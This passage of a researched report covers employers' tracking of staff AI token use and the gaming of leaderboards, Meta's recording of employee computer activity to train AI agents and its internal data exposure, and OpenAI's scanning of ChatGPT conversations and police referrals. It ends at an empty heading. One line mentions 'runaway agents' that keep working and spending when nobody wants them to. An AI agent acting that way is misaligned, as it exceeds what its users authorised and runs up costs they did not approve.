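H&M's notes were much harder to discover, however. Amazon's employees used the scanners all day and received letters based on the data, so they knew enough to complain to CNIL. H&M's employees had never seen the notes about them, and managers kept adding to these for at least five years, until an incorrect setting exposed them.

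## Employers' counts of AI use, from billing data to performance measure

Amazon's scanners timed warehouse staff as a by-product of tracking stock, and office workers' AI tools now produce similar data as a by-product of billing. AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. Billing therefore requires a count of tokens, which is usually linked to the account of the person who used them. In 2025 and 2026, several large employers used such counts to see which staff had taken up AI, and some used them in promotions and annual reviews.

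### What an AI tool records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises telemetry so that a company can read records from many programs in one place. Its generative AI conventions list what a program should record when it sends a request to a model. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project had not officially released them by late August 2026, so details may change. The fields below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, and those for tools that a model can call, such as a flight search, come from its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

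| Field | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | Chat | Required |
| Model requested | GPT-4 | Required if available |
| Conversation identifier | A string of letters and digits | Required if available |
| Tokens read and written | 100 and 180 | Recommended |
| Name of the tool the model called | Flights | Recommended |
| What the model sent to the tool and got back | A place and a date; a forecast | Off unless someone turns it on |
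| The user's messages and the model's answers | "Weather in Paris?" | Off unless someone turns it on |

None of these fields identifies the user, but commercial products often add one that does. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding assistant, Claude Code, can send usage data to an employer's own servers. If the employer turns on this export and staff sign in with Claude accounts, each record includes the employee's email address, the time, the model, the tokens and the estimated cost. The data also include how long the employee spent typing and reading, how many lines of code the assistant changed, and how often the employee rejected its edits. The guide *Claude Code*, from the monitoring company Last9, describes a cost figure already broken down by model and email address, which a manager could sort to rank staff by AI spending.

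### Who can turn on the text

OpenTelemetry says it leaves out prompts and answers by default because they are sensitive, may fall under privacy regulations, and are often long, which makes them more expensive to store. A company may also want to give different people access to operational data and to what users wrote. An earlier version of its guidance, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, let programs record the text as long as they offered a way to turn recording off. The default has therefore become stricter, which is the opposite of scope creep.

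Engineers still have good reasons to turn on text recording, apart from any legal duty to keep logs. Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer the wrong delivery date. The log shows which model was used, 1,200 tokens in, 90 out and no error, all of which looks normal. Without the text, an engineer can't tell whether the customer's question was ambiguous, the model misread the order or the order itself was wrong. The guide *GenAI Semantic Conventions* adds that full text lets engineers reproduce a fault exactly and build test sets from real use. Its compromises include recording text only during development, removing sensitive passages or keeping just a sample. For systems in everyday use that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the ordinary log. This lets an engineer open the faulty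 conversation without giving finance staff who read the token totals access to any conversations.

An employer can sometimes turn on data collection that is off by default. In Claude Code, an administrator can apply settings to everyone's machine at once, and a single setting adds the text of prompts and, unless the administrator blocks it, the text of answers. Defaults also differ between Anthropic's products. Niemi, writing for the software firm Elastic, reports that monitoring for Claude Cowork includes full details automatically once a company has set it up. According to Anthropic's page on Cowork, the monitoring lets administrators see user prompts.

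OpenTelemetry's precautions about text did little to stop employers from later using the data to measure performance. To judge people by how much they use AI, an employer needs only each person's name and a count of their use, and Claude Code exports both without the text.

### From the bill to the leaderboard

Cost control is the easiest use to defend. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* that Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months and then capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, cuts off an employee's access if their spending jumps within a day, but the employee can restore it if the spending was deliberate. Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, told Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the cutoff had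 caught "runaway agents" (AI systems that keep working and spending when nobody wants them to) and exposed bugs in the company's infrastructure.

Employers that pay for AI tools also want to know whether staff use them. Outlook Business, citing Business Insider, describes a dashboard in KPMG's US advisory division, which has about 10,000 staff. Employees can see their own AI use, compare it with their peers' and check it against a target, which for many is 75 per cent. Some complained that the tracking was inaccurate and that people could inflate their figures. AI News, also relying on Business Insider, reports in *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (2026) that internal systems at JPMorgan Chase label some of the bank's roughly 65,000 engineers and technologists "light users" and others "heavy users".

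A leaderboard shows employees' AI use to everyone, while a dashboard might show it only to the employee and a manager. At Meta, an employee used company data to build a leaderboard on the intranet and named it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude. It covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the staff covered had used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. The average was about 700 million tokens each, far more text than anyone could read in a month. Gergely calculated that the tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta probably paid much less.

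Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, also began with employees. It ranked people by their token use on Kiro, the company's platform for software developers. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that heavy users earned badges and that, according to an internal announcement, the project was meant to show staff how AI could speed up development. At both companies, figures on individual use reached thousands of colleagues, though as far as anyone has documented, senior management had not planned this.

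### Counts in promotions and reviews

KPMG provides the best evidence that AI use affects careers, because a named executive confirmed it. In Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews* (2025), Niale Cleobury, the firm's global AI workforce lead, said that KPMG was already tracking use through data from tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, and that 2026 reviews would assess how well staff had met its AI objectives. According to People Matters, KPMG says it wants to encourage AI use rather than mandate it, though employees whose annual reviews cover those objectives may see little difference.

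In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture began collecting weekly log-ins to its AI tools for some senior employees, according to *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. The Financial Times obtained an internal email telling these employees that use of the tools would be "a visible input to talent discussions" about that summer's promotions to leadership. In a statement, Accenture did not dispute the email and said that its strategy required adopting the latest tools. Two people, speaking anonymously, criticised the tools and called some of them "broken slop generators". The policy exempts staff in 12 European countries, possibly because of stricter data protection and employment law there.

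*Goldman Sachs’ tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn’t useful* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Google had started evaluating some software engineers on their use of AI. It also notes that Google confirmed this in part, with a spokesperson saying that managers could decide whether to take AI use into account. The evidence about JPMorgan is weaker, since the report says only that usage *may* influence reviews.

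Salesforce, a business software company, disputes part of what its staff allege. *Salesforce Is Tracking How Employees Use AI* (Semjonova, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that senior people tracked token use on a leaderboard linked to employees' performance profiles and noted who was doing badly. The company replied that it had no "companywide" leaderboards and used dashboards to understand adoption and identify roadblocks. Both statements could be true if individual departments keep their own leaderboards.

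The most serious allegation concerns layoffs at Meta. Semjonova reports that 26 former employees have sued the company. They allege that it chose whom to dismiss using AI systems, performance ratings, and keystroke and activity data, and that employees' AI use was among the factors. Meta says that the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. No court has yet tested the allegations, but they raise a real problem with activity counts. Someone on medical or parental leave for three months uses no tokens, and a manager who sees only the total could mistake them for someone who refuses to use AI.

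Accenture's policy isn't scope creep in Koops's sense, because the firm told the people concerned what it would count and why. Amazon is harder to classify. *‘That doesn't sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that Amazon told employees the token counts would not affect their reviews, and that several employees feared managers were watching the counts anyway. If they were, that would fit Koops's definition closely, and employees would have trouble proving it, because a manager can look at a ranking and remember it without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) listed Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, among employers that were tying AI use to advancement and pay.

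### Needless tasks

Employees soon found ways to raise their numbers. At Amazon, some had AI agents perform pointless actions to climb KiroRank, according to HRD's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Several admitted cheating to the technology news site 404 Media, including one who did so after management said they weren't using AI enough.

A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that they asked the AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, even though getting the answer that way took ten times as long. They also had it build prototypes of features they never meant to work on, and gave it jobs they could have done faster by hand. The engineer was fairly new and worried about job security, and did this to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", not to top Microsoft's leaderboard.

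According to a Salesforce engineer who spoke to Gergely, staff there could look up any colleague's token spending. A program on their computers also showed the minimum the company expected them to spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Many worked out the average and spent slightly more. If everyone did this, the average would keep rising even if nobody found new uses for AI.

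Engineers at Meta, also anonymous, told Gergely that the people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, which colleagues could confirm by opening their prompts. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta had wanted the extra activity all along so it could train its next coding model on the recorded sessions. This is only a guess, but it would be another use of the same records.

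Meta took down its leaderboard in April 2026, a day after The Information reported the token totals. Amazon closed the KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May, according to Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff. Amazon's internal announcement said that the leaderboard had achieved its goal, but employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Treadwell said that padded usage had raised costs, so the employees were at least partly right. Amazon called the dashboard "not a formal or approved tool" in a statement quoted in Analytics Insight's *Amazon Scraps AI Leaderboard After Employees Begin ‘Tokenmaxxing’*. Amazon still counts tokens to measure costs, as Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026) notes, so closing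 the leaderboard removed the public ranking but left the company with the data behind it.

### Why the counts stopped measuring adoption

Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, applies to token counts. When workers aren't judged on the count, they mostly run an AI tool because they have some use for it, so a high count is reasonable evidence that they find it useful. Once they are judged on it, they also have a reason to run the tool just to raise the count, and the employer can't tell from the number which reason applied. The call-centre workers who recorded conversations with answering machines as sales responded to their targets in the same way.

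Token counts were a poor measure of skill even before anyone padded them. Two engineers might fix the same bug with very different counts. The first knows the code and tells the assistant exactly where to look, which takes 40,000 tokens. The second lets it search the whole program several times, which takes 400,000. The second engineer's count is ten times as high, although the first used AI better. SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, quotes the analyst Jake Paul on an older version of this mistake. Paul says that IBM spent decades evaluating engineers by the lines of code they wrote, and got bloated software.

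Padding also distorts the figures most for staff who struggle with AI, the people an employer most needs to know about. A company would look for them among the low counts, but they have the strongest reason to inflate theirs. One of Semjonova's sources said that some Salesforce employees were afraid to admit that they needed help. Padded counts are still accurate for billing. Amazon did use the tokens that its staff wasted, and had to bear the cost.

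### Which purposes need names

Employers have good reasons to measure adoption. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Executives at large accounting and consulting firms told the Financial Times that senior managers and partners had been harder to persuade than junior staff. DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, found that about 30 per cent of developers trust AI output only a little or not at all. Writing for DORA, Conaway (2026) argues in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* that teams can't benefit from tools they never try, and that high counts can help identify people with good methods to teach. Conaway still concludes that leaderboards do more harm than good, partly because people competing for rank may keep their best methods to themselves.

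Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, has defended heavy use, saying that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. This may be true of that engineer, but excellent engineers may have more worthwhile things for AI to do, so other people wouldn't necessarily do better work if they used more tokens.

Most of these aims don't require a manager to see anyone's name.

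| Employer's purpose | What would serve it | Does a manager need names? |
|---|---|---|
| Set budgets | Totals for each team or cost centre | No |
| Stop a runaway agent | An automatic limit on each account | No, the software can alert the employee |
| Find out whether staff use a tool | The share of each team that used it this month | No |
| Find people who need training | Open courses and confidential help | Only if those who need it don't come forward |
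| Find people who can teach others | Volunteers, or a list of heavy users | Names help, but volunteers may be enough |
| Investigate a data leak | The full record for one account | No, but security staff do |

Employers can already do much of this with existing software. Claude Code lets them label records by team or cost centre, and Anthropic suggests filtering out the email address if it is a concern. The employer has to set up that filter, whereas prompt text is protected by default. To count how many people used a tool, the software must be able to tell accounts apart, but a random code for each account is enough. If a dashboard shows that four people in a team of five used AI this month, their manager can probably guess who didn't, so the employer should report only on larger groups.

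Accenture could fairly object that it sells advice on AI, and that a leader who never uses AI can't give good advice on it. That is a strong reason to assess individuals, but it does little to justify counting log-ins, which take a few seconds and require no skill. Accenture could instead ask candidates for promotion to show what they have done with the tools for a client.

Goldman Sachs measures results instead. Its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, oversees 12,000 engineers and looks at how quickly teams turn an idea into working software. Argenti says that when a team becomes more productive, its backlog shrinks rapidly. He compares tracking individual use to watching one player on a team that scores only by passing the ball. Conaway likewise recommends measuring token use by team, application or purpose. Goldman can still see exactly how much each employee uses AI, so a later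 manager would have the data to rank them.

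## Meta's recording of employees' computer use to train AI

The token counts on Meta's leaderboard measured how much employees used AI, but not how they did the rest of their jobs. In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that new software on their work computers would also record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta planned to use the recordings to teach AI agents to operate a computer as people do. Two months later it suspended the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), after an engineer warned that anyone in the company could open the data.

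### What Meta promised

The software was to run only on an approved list of more than 200 applications and websites. RTÉ names Google, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, the code-hosting site GitHub and the messaging service Slack among them. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) cites a memo that described the approved applications and websites as work-related and told staff they could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work".

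Gmail was also on the list. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when staff worried about this, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth replied that "it may be best not to check personal email on your work computer". He also told them they could not opt out on a company laptop.

Meta promised to install the software only on US employees' computers, since European law ruled out its use in Europe. It said it had safeguards for "sensitive content" and would not use the data in performance reviews. According to the news aggregator AskFuzz, Meta also said the data would "not be used for any other purpose". Bosworth said the project had passed a privacy review, and when someone asked what kind, he answered, "the usual kind?" He later described the programme as "tightly controlled" and said its data had the same storage and access controls as other sensitive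 data.

These promises were fairly specific, and they ruled out the use that office workers have most often had reason to fear. They did not address the fear among Meta's staff that software would replace them. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and Bosworth wrote of a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Platformer compared the programme to Taylor's time studies, which skilled workers had feared would let lower-paid workers replace them.

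### Why recording a screen takes in so much

An AI agent that operates a computer typically receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as clicking on a point or typing a word, and repeats the process with a new screenshot showing the result. A developer can train the agent on recordings that pair what a person saw with what the person did next. The recordings need screenshots because the model can't tell what a click 400 pixels from the left edge of the screen was for unless it can see the menu that was there.

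But a screenshot shows whatever else is on the screen as well. Suppose an employee is filling in an expense claim. This hypothetical example separates what an agent could learn from what the recording might also contain:

| What the software captures | What it teaches an agent | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements and clicks | Which menu the employee opened and which option they chose | When they were working |
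| Keystrokes | Which shortcuts they used and which boxes they filled in | A password, or a message to their doctor typed between two boxes |
| Screenshots | How the form is laid out and how it changes after each click | A colleague's chat message, a bank statement, the subject lines of 20 emails |

Software can skip a marked password field, but it will have trouble recognising a password someone pastes into a chat. Employees also worried about immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Large employers sponsor visas and provide health insurance, so people have legitimate reasons to open such documents at work.

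How much of this is surplus depends on what the agent is supposed to learn. Meta's standard example was basic computer use. It said in its announcement that models were good at coding but still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. An agent can learn those from a form full of invented names. But an agent that will "primarily do the work" also has to know which option to choose, and the reason for the choice is often in an email or a chat. For that purpose, the content of the screen may be the most valuable part of the recording. The software collected enough to serve this broader purpose, although Meta justified the programme as a way to teach basic computer use.

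### What employees learned in May

A Reuters report of 29 May, republished by Allwork.Space as *Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), described employees' complaints that the software sent so much data that some of them used up a month's home internet allowance within days. Meta acknowledged in a question-and-answer document that the software would also capture activity when someone abroad emailed or chatted with a US colleague who had it.

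Meta could therefore keep its promise to install the software only on US computers and still record people elsewhere. Its spokesperson Dave Arnold said that the company had notified non-US employees, and that the focus was on how people use computers, not on what their screens show. He did not mention notifying people outside Meta, such as suppliers, or relatives writing to an employee's Gmail account. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB argued that staff had written their messages to do their jobs, and that feeding these into an AI model was incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish data protection regulator that recording screen content was not part of the tool's "primary purpose". That is hard to reconcile with its own memo, which said the screenshots were meant to give the training data context.

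According to the same document, Meta would "dissociate" the recordings from information identifying the employee, and so could not look up or delete any one person's data. But a picture of an employee's inbox can still identify them after their name is removed from the file. The measure could therefore leave recordings identifiable while making it impossible for employees to have them deleted.

One employee analysed the software's log files with the help of Anthropic's Claude. She concluded that Meta had attached the programme to its existing data security software. By her account, this gave the programme access to code changes, the web addresses employees visited, the times their computers slept and woke, and anything they copied and pasted, which it stored unencrypted. She wrote that so much data could produce an AI "that knows which dropdown to click" and what to do next. Other employees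 repeated the analysis and got the same result. Arnold called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not discuss the details, and the employee's post later disappeared from the internal site.

If she was right, this part of the programme is a clear case of scope creep. Staff would have accepted the security software as protection against leaks and hackers, and Meta would have used it for a second purpose that the April announcement did not mention. The repeated analysis makes her account more credible, but Meta has not released anything that would confirm or refute it.

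### The petition and the half-hour pause

In May, more than 1,600 employees signed the internal *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative*, and the number later passed 1,800. The petition asked Meta to commit to never collecting "computer use data" from employees, contract workers or interns to train AI. It said that staff had asked which privacy reviews the project had undergone but received no completed review. It also said that executives had been allowed to opt out, and argued that this suggested the leadership did not trust its own safeguards. The petition warned of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure" and cited Meta's record, including a €91 million fine in 2024 for storing users' passwords in plain text.

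Some employees resisted more directly. heise online's *After protests* reports that they handed out flyers at several US sites, that some repeatedly ignored the consent prompt, and that others found device settings that disabled the software. Because Meta required employees to consent, clicking "agree" is weak evidence that they did so willingly.

Meta made concessions on 2 June. *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (Allwork.Space, 2026) describes a memo in which Stephane Kasriel, a vice-president in the AI unit, wrote that employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, after which it would restart automatically. People who handled sensitive material, had slow home internet or worked in the field with little access to power could apply for an exemption. Kasriel added that Meta remained "confident in the privacy protections we put in place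 at launch".

The pause helps with private business that an employee can plan, such as booking a medical appointment, but much less with unexpected messages. If a colleague writes that she is getting divorced, the software may have captured the message before the recipient can pause it, and the colleague has no way to pause the recording on the recipient's computer.

According to heise online, Meta also said in the memo that the system would summarise activities instead of recording the exact words people typed. This change was probably more valuable, because it minimises the data collected and applies to everyone without their having to remember anything. It also makes it less clear why Meta needed the exact words in April. Amazon similarly weakened its case for keeping scans for a month when it offered to delete them after a week. The memo also said that strict controls let only a few engineers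 see the raw data.

### The open tables

On Monday 22 June, less than three weeks later, a Meta engineer issued an internal security notice. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the notice described employee data "across 45,000 hive tables" as exposed. Hive is a system for storing and searching very large datasets. The number of tables doesn't show how many people were affected, but the contents were sensitive: full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, and "people and performance data". Anyone inside the company could access them.

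Meta rated the incident SEV 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe), according to *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026). The article quotes one employee who saw no sign of malicious access but was "incensed" that Meta had not locked the data down as promised. *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (Allwork.Space, 2026) includes a comment from another employee, who wrote that thousands of staff had opened tax and medical records on their work computers after being told that Meta would protect the data and use it only after "aggressive filtering". It also reports that the software was still recording that afternoon because the pause took time to reach every computer.

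Bosworth told staff that the access control lists, which determine who can open which data, were misconfigured. He conceded that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review, and said that Meta needed to "track down every data access". Publicly, the company said it had no indication that any employee had accessed data improperly. Meta then suspended the programme. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that the company told the magazine about the suspension before it told its staff.

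AskFuzz gives a slightly longer history. It reports that, according to Kasriel, the problem was first discovered on Thursday 18 June and engineers issued a fix within four hours, but the fix left the data accessible. If that is correct, Meta kept recording employees for four days after learning that the data store was insecure, apparently without checking that the fix had worked.

In mid-September Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reported that the programme was suspended but not cancelled, and that participation would be optional if Meta revived it. Meta had not explained how it had used the recordings or whether it had trained any model on them. As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported that Meta had restarted or cancelled the programme. Meta also doesn't appear to have said what will happen to the two months of data it already holds. When Congress stopped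 new time studies at the arsenals in 1915, it similarly did not require managers to give up the old ones.

### Which limits failed

Access control was the clearest failure, and Meta admits it. The company had a written standard, a review and a senior executive's assurance, but none of these could show whether the settings on 45,000 tables were right. Someone could have checked by trying to open the tables from an ordinary employee's account, before launch and regularly afterwards. A wrong setting also exposed H&M's notes on its employees, though Meta's staff, unlike H&M's, knew they were being recorded.

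The limits on collection were weak because a list of 200 approved applications that includes Gmail excludes very little of an office worker's day. Filtering was supposed to remove sensitive material afterwards, but the exposed tables contained private conversations, so either the filters missed them or Meta stored the data before filtering it. In either case, the access controls were the only real protection.

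Meta may have kept its promise about performance reviews. The exposed tables may contain "performance data" only because the software also recorded managers, who write reviews on their computers. A lawsuit over Meta's layoffs alleges that keystroke and activity data helped the company choose whom to dismiss, which Meta disputes. So far there is no public evidence that a manager used MCI recordings to judge anyone.

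However, the access failure made that promise much harder to verify. When only a few engineers could open the recordings, a manager who wanted to use them would have had to ask, and somebody could have refused. Once everyone could open them, keeping the promise depended on thousands of people choosing not to look. Meta's access logs should show who opened the recordings, if the logs are complete, but employees have to rely on the company's account of what the logs contain.

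Whether the programme as a whole was scope creep depends on which people one considers. Meta told its US employees about the recording and the reason for it, so for them most of it was an open decision that they could fight and did. People outside the company who wrote to those employees had no chance to object. Their messages also became training data, and most of those people probably still don't know.

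### Meta's argument and narrower designs

A Meta spokesperson told Platformer that the company runs the programme because agents "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. The internet contains vast amounts of text for training language models but few recordings of people doing office work. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI unit, said in 2024, when he ran the data company Scale AI, that there was "no pool of really valuable agent data" available. Mark Zuckerberg also told staff, in a meeting whose audio leaked, that models learn from watching smart people, and that Meta's employees were on average considerably more intelligent than the contractors it could hire for the purpose.

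The argument for using real examples is sound. People at work change their minds, recover from mistakes and switch between windows, and an agent trained only on tidy demonstrations might fail when something goes wrong. This supports collecting some real work from some people, but it doesn't show that Meta needed to record nearly all of its US staff, all day, with no way to refuse. If executives could opt out, as the petition says, Meta was already willing to do without data from some of its most experienced people.

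Meta could have tried at least three narrower designs. These are proposals, and nobody has shown publicly how well an agent trained using any of them would perform at the company.

One option is to use test accounts. Meta would set up copies of common office software, fill them with invented customers, invoices and messages, and ask people to complete tasks in them. The recordings could then not expose anyone's medical records, even if every access control failed. This design suits the skills Meta named in its announcement well, because a dropdown menu works the same way on an invented invoice as on a real one. It suits complicated work less well, because someone has to invent the complications. Building the copies would cost money, but Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

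Another option is to pay volunteers from Meta's own staff, which would address Zuckerberg's point about contractors. Five hundred people recording two hours a week would produce about 52,000 hours of real work in a year. Meta does not appear to have said how many hours it needs, so it's unclear whether that would be enough. Volunteers could choose tasks that involve no private material, and would know when they were being recorded. The choice would have to be genuine, though, and in a company cutting a tenth of its workforce, employees may volunteer because they fear what their manager will think if they don't. Meta could reduce that pressure by not telling managers who volunteered.

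The third is to keep each recording on the employee's computer until they have watched a replay and cut or blurred anything private. This would deal with the unexpected message about a divorce, provided the employee notices it and considers the colleague's privacy as well as their own. But even at ten times normal speed, reviewing an eight-hour day would take 48 minutes, and most people would soon approve everything without looking. Reviewing a five-minute task would take 30 seconds, so the design works only if people record short tasks that they select. Software on the laptop could do a first pass, removing personal information before the employee reviews the recording. A company could use a tool like Privacy Filter, an openly available model for finding and removing such information, which OpenAI released in the week that journalists revealed the programme.

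Meta could combine these approaches, using test accounts for basic skills and volunteers' reviewed recordings for work that is hard to imitate. That would address most complaints about passwords, health records and other people's messages. Employees who object to training software that may replace them would still object, even if Meta collected nothing private and stored the recordings securely.

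## ChatGPT's safety monitoring and referrals to the police

OpenAI's software searches ChatGPT conversations for signs that someone may hurt another person, reviewers read the ones it flags, and the company reports some users to the police. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, and many of them tell it things they would never tell an employer. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators first looked for other problems, such as fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material.

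### From a flagged message to a police report

OpenAI's April post *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process step by step. Software first searches conversations at scale, using reasoning models, blocklists, classifiers that sort messages into categories, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known files. This software is an AI monitor as this report uses the term.

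A trained reviewer reads flagged conversations in context and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a longer investigation. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. If the reviewer passes a case on, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

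Suppose a user writes that he could strangle his landlord. If the rest of the conversation shows that he is angry because the heating has been off for a week, the reviewer closes the case. If he has also asked on three evenings what time the landlord gets home, the reviewer should refer the case. The reviewer has to read the rest of the conversation to tell these cases apart, so even a user whom OpenAI clears has had a stranger read his messages.

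The rules are stricter when the police request the data. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) requires US police to have a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the text of conversations, except in an emergency. OpenAI also promises to notify the user first, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. When OpenAI reports someone on its own initiative, it decides whether the danger is serious enough, without prior review by a judge. The April post describes a way to appeal a ban but not a referral.

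### The August 2025 disclosure

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) is mainly about users in mental distress, but it also explains that a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. OpenAI said it "may refer" a case to the police if the team found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". It was not reporting users who might harm themselves, citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". By April 2026, the wording on threats to others had changed from "may refer" to "notify".

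The disclosure angered many users. Al-Sibai noted in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that chief executive Sam Altman had recently called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the kind of privacy people expect from a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Users who had heard him had some reason to think nobody would pass on what they typed.

This practice comes close to scope creep in Koops's sense. OpenAI disclosed it when it was already in use, in a few sentences of a long post on another subject. Two months before the post, the company's staff had debated whether to report a user in Canada.

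### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account whose messages referred to gun violence. McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy writes that the software flagged the conversations several times, that employees debated whether to refer the case to the police, and that company leaders decided it did not meet their threshold for referral. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

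On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI then contacted the investigators. After the police released the attacker's name, the company found a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa after the Wall Street Journal revealed the earlier ban. Justice minister Sean Fraser said that if the company did not change its approach very quickly, the government would. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's head of global policy replied in a letter that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in June 2025, but would refer the same account under its current criteria (O'Leary, 2026).

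It is hard to judge whether the reviewers misapplied the old threshold, because OpenAI had not released the conversations to the public or the Canadian government when ministers first raised the case. *The chatbot murder guide* (Grenada Chronicle, 2026), an Al Jazeera article, cites reports that ChatGPT gave the user advice about a weapon. The reviewers' decision is much harder to defend if they had those messages in June 2025 than if the messages came later from the second account.

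### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter lists several changes to the monitoring system, each of which expands it in at least one of the six ways that the badge reader system expanded.

| Change | What it does | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| More flexible criteria for referral | Reviewers can refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a means and a time | Consequences, since words that once led only to a ban can now bring the police |
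| Direct contacts with Canadian police | Reports reach the right people sooner | Recipients |
| Stronger detection of returning users | OpenAI tries to recognise a banned person behind a new account | Kinds of data, and probably the retention period, because it needs something to compare new accounts with |
| Periodic review of detection thresholds | The software may start to flag weaker signals | People, if a lower threshold puts more users' conversations in front of reviewers |

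None of these changes adds a new use, because OpenAI was already willing to report users. OpenAI made most of them openly, under pressure from elected ministers, and set them out in a public letter. But O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made the first change, loosening its criteria, "several months ago", before the shooting, and the August post had given only the older threshold.

If the looser criteria were already in force before the attack, OpenAI seems not to have applied them to accounts it had already banned. Doing so could have brought this account back to someone's attention. But it would also have required OpenAI to keep banned users' conversations longer, for months, in case its rules changed, including those of people it had banned by mistake.

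OpenAI announced more changes on 30 October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations. Ending a conversation is a mild consequence, and the software can do it without showing the messages to anyone.

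### The case for telling the police

The victims' families and the government of British Columbia argue that OpenAI had a warning and should have acted on it. Their case is strong because OpenAI's software had already picked out the account among hundreds of millions, and people had read the messages and judged them serious enough for a ban. The ban kept the user off one account but did not protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge. Solomon made a similar point after meeting OpenAI, writing that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake".

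The police can also learn things that a company reading messages can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened someone before. That information may greatly change how they interpret an ambiguous conversation.

In a Florida case, a referral worked as intended. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a USA Today report, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Officers who checked on the woman learned that he had been harassing her by phone and on social media. She had kept screenshots, which made it clear that he was doing more than venting to a chatbot. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and a written threat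 to kill, and received eight years' probation.

### The case for restraint

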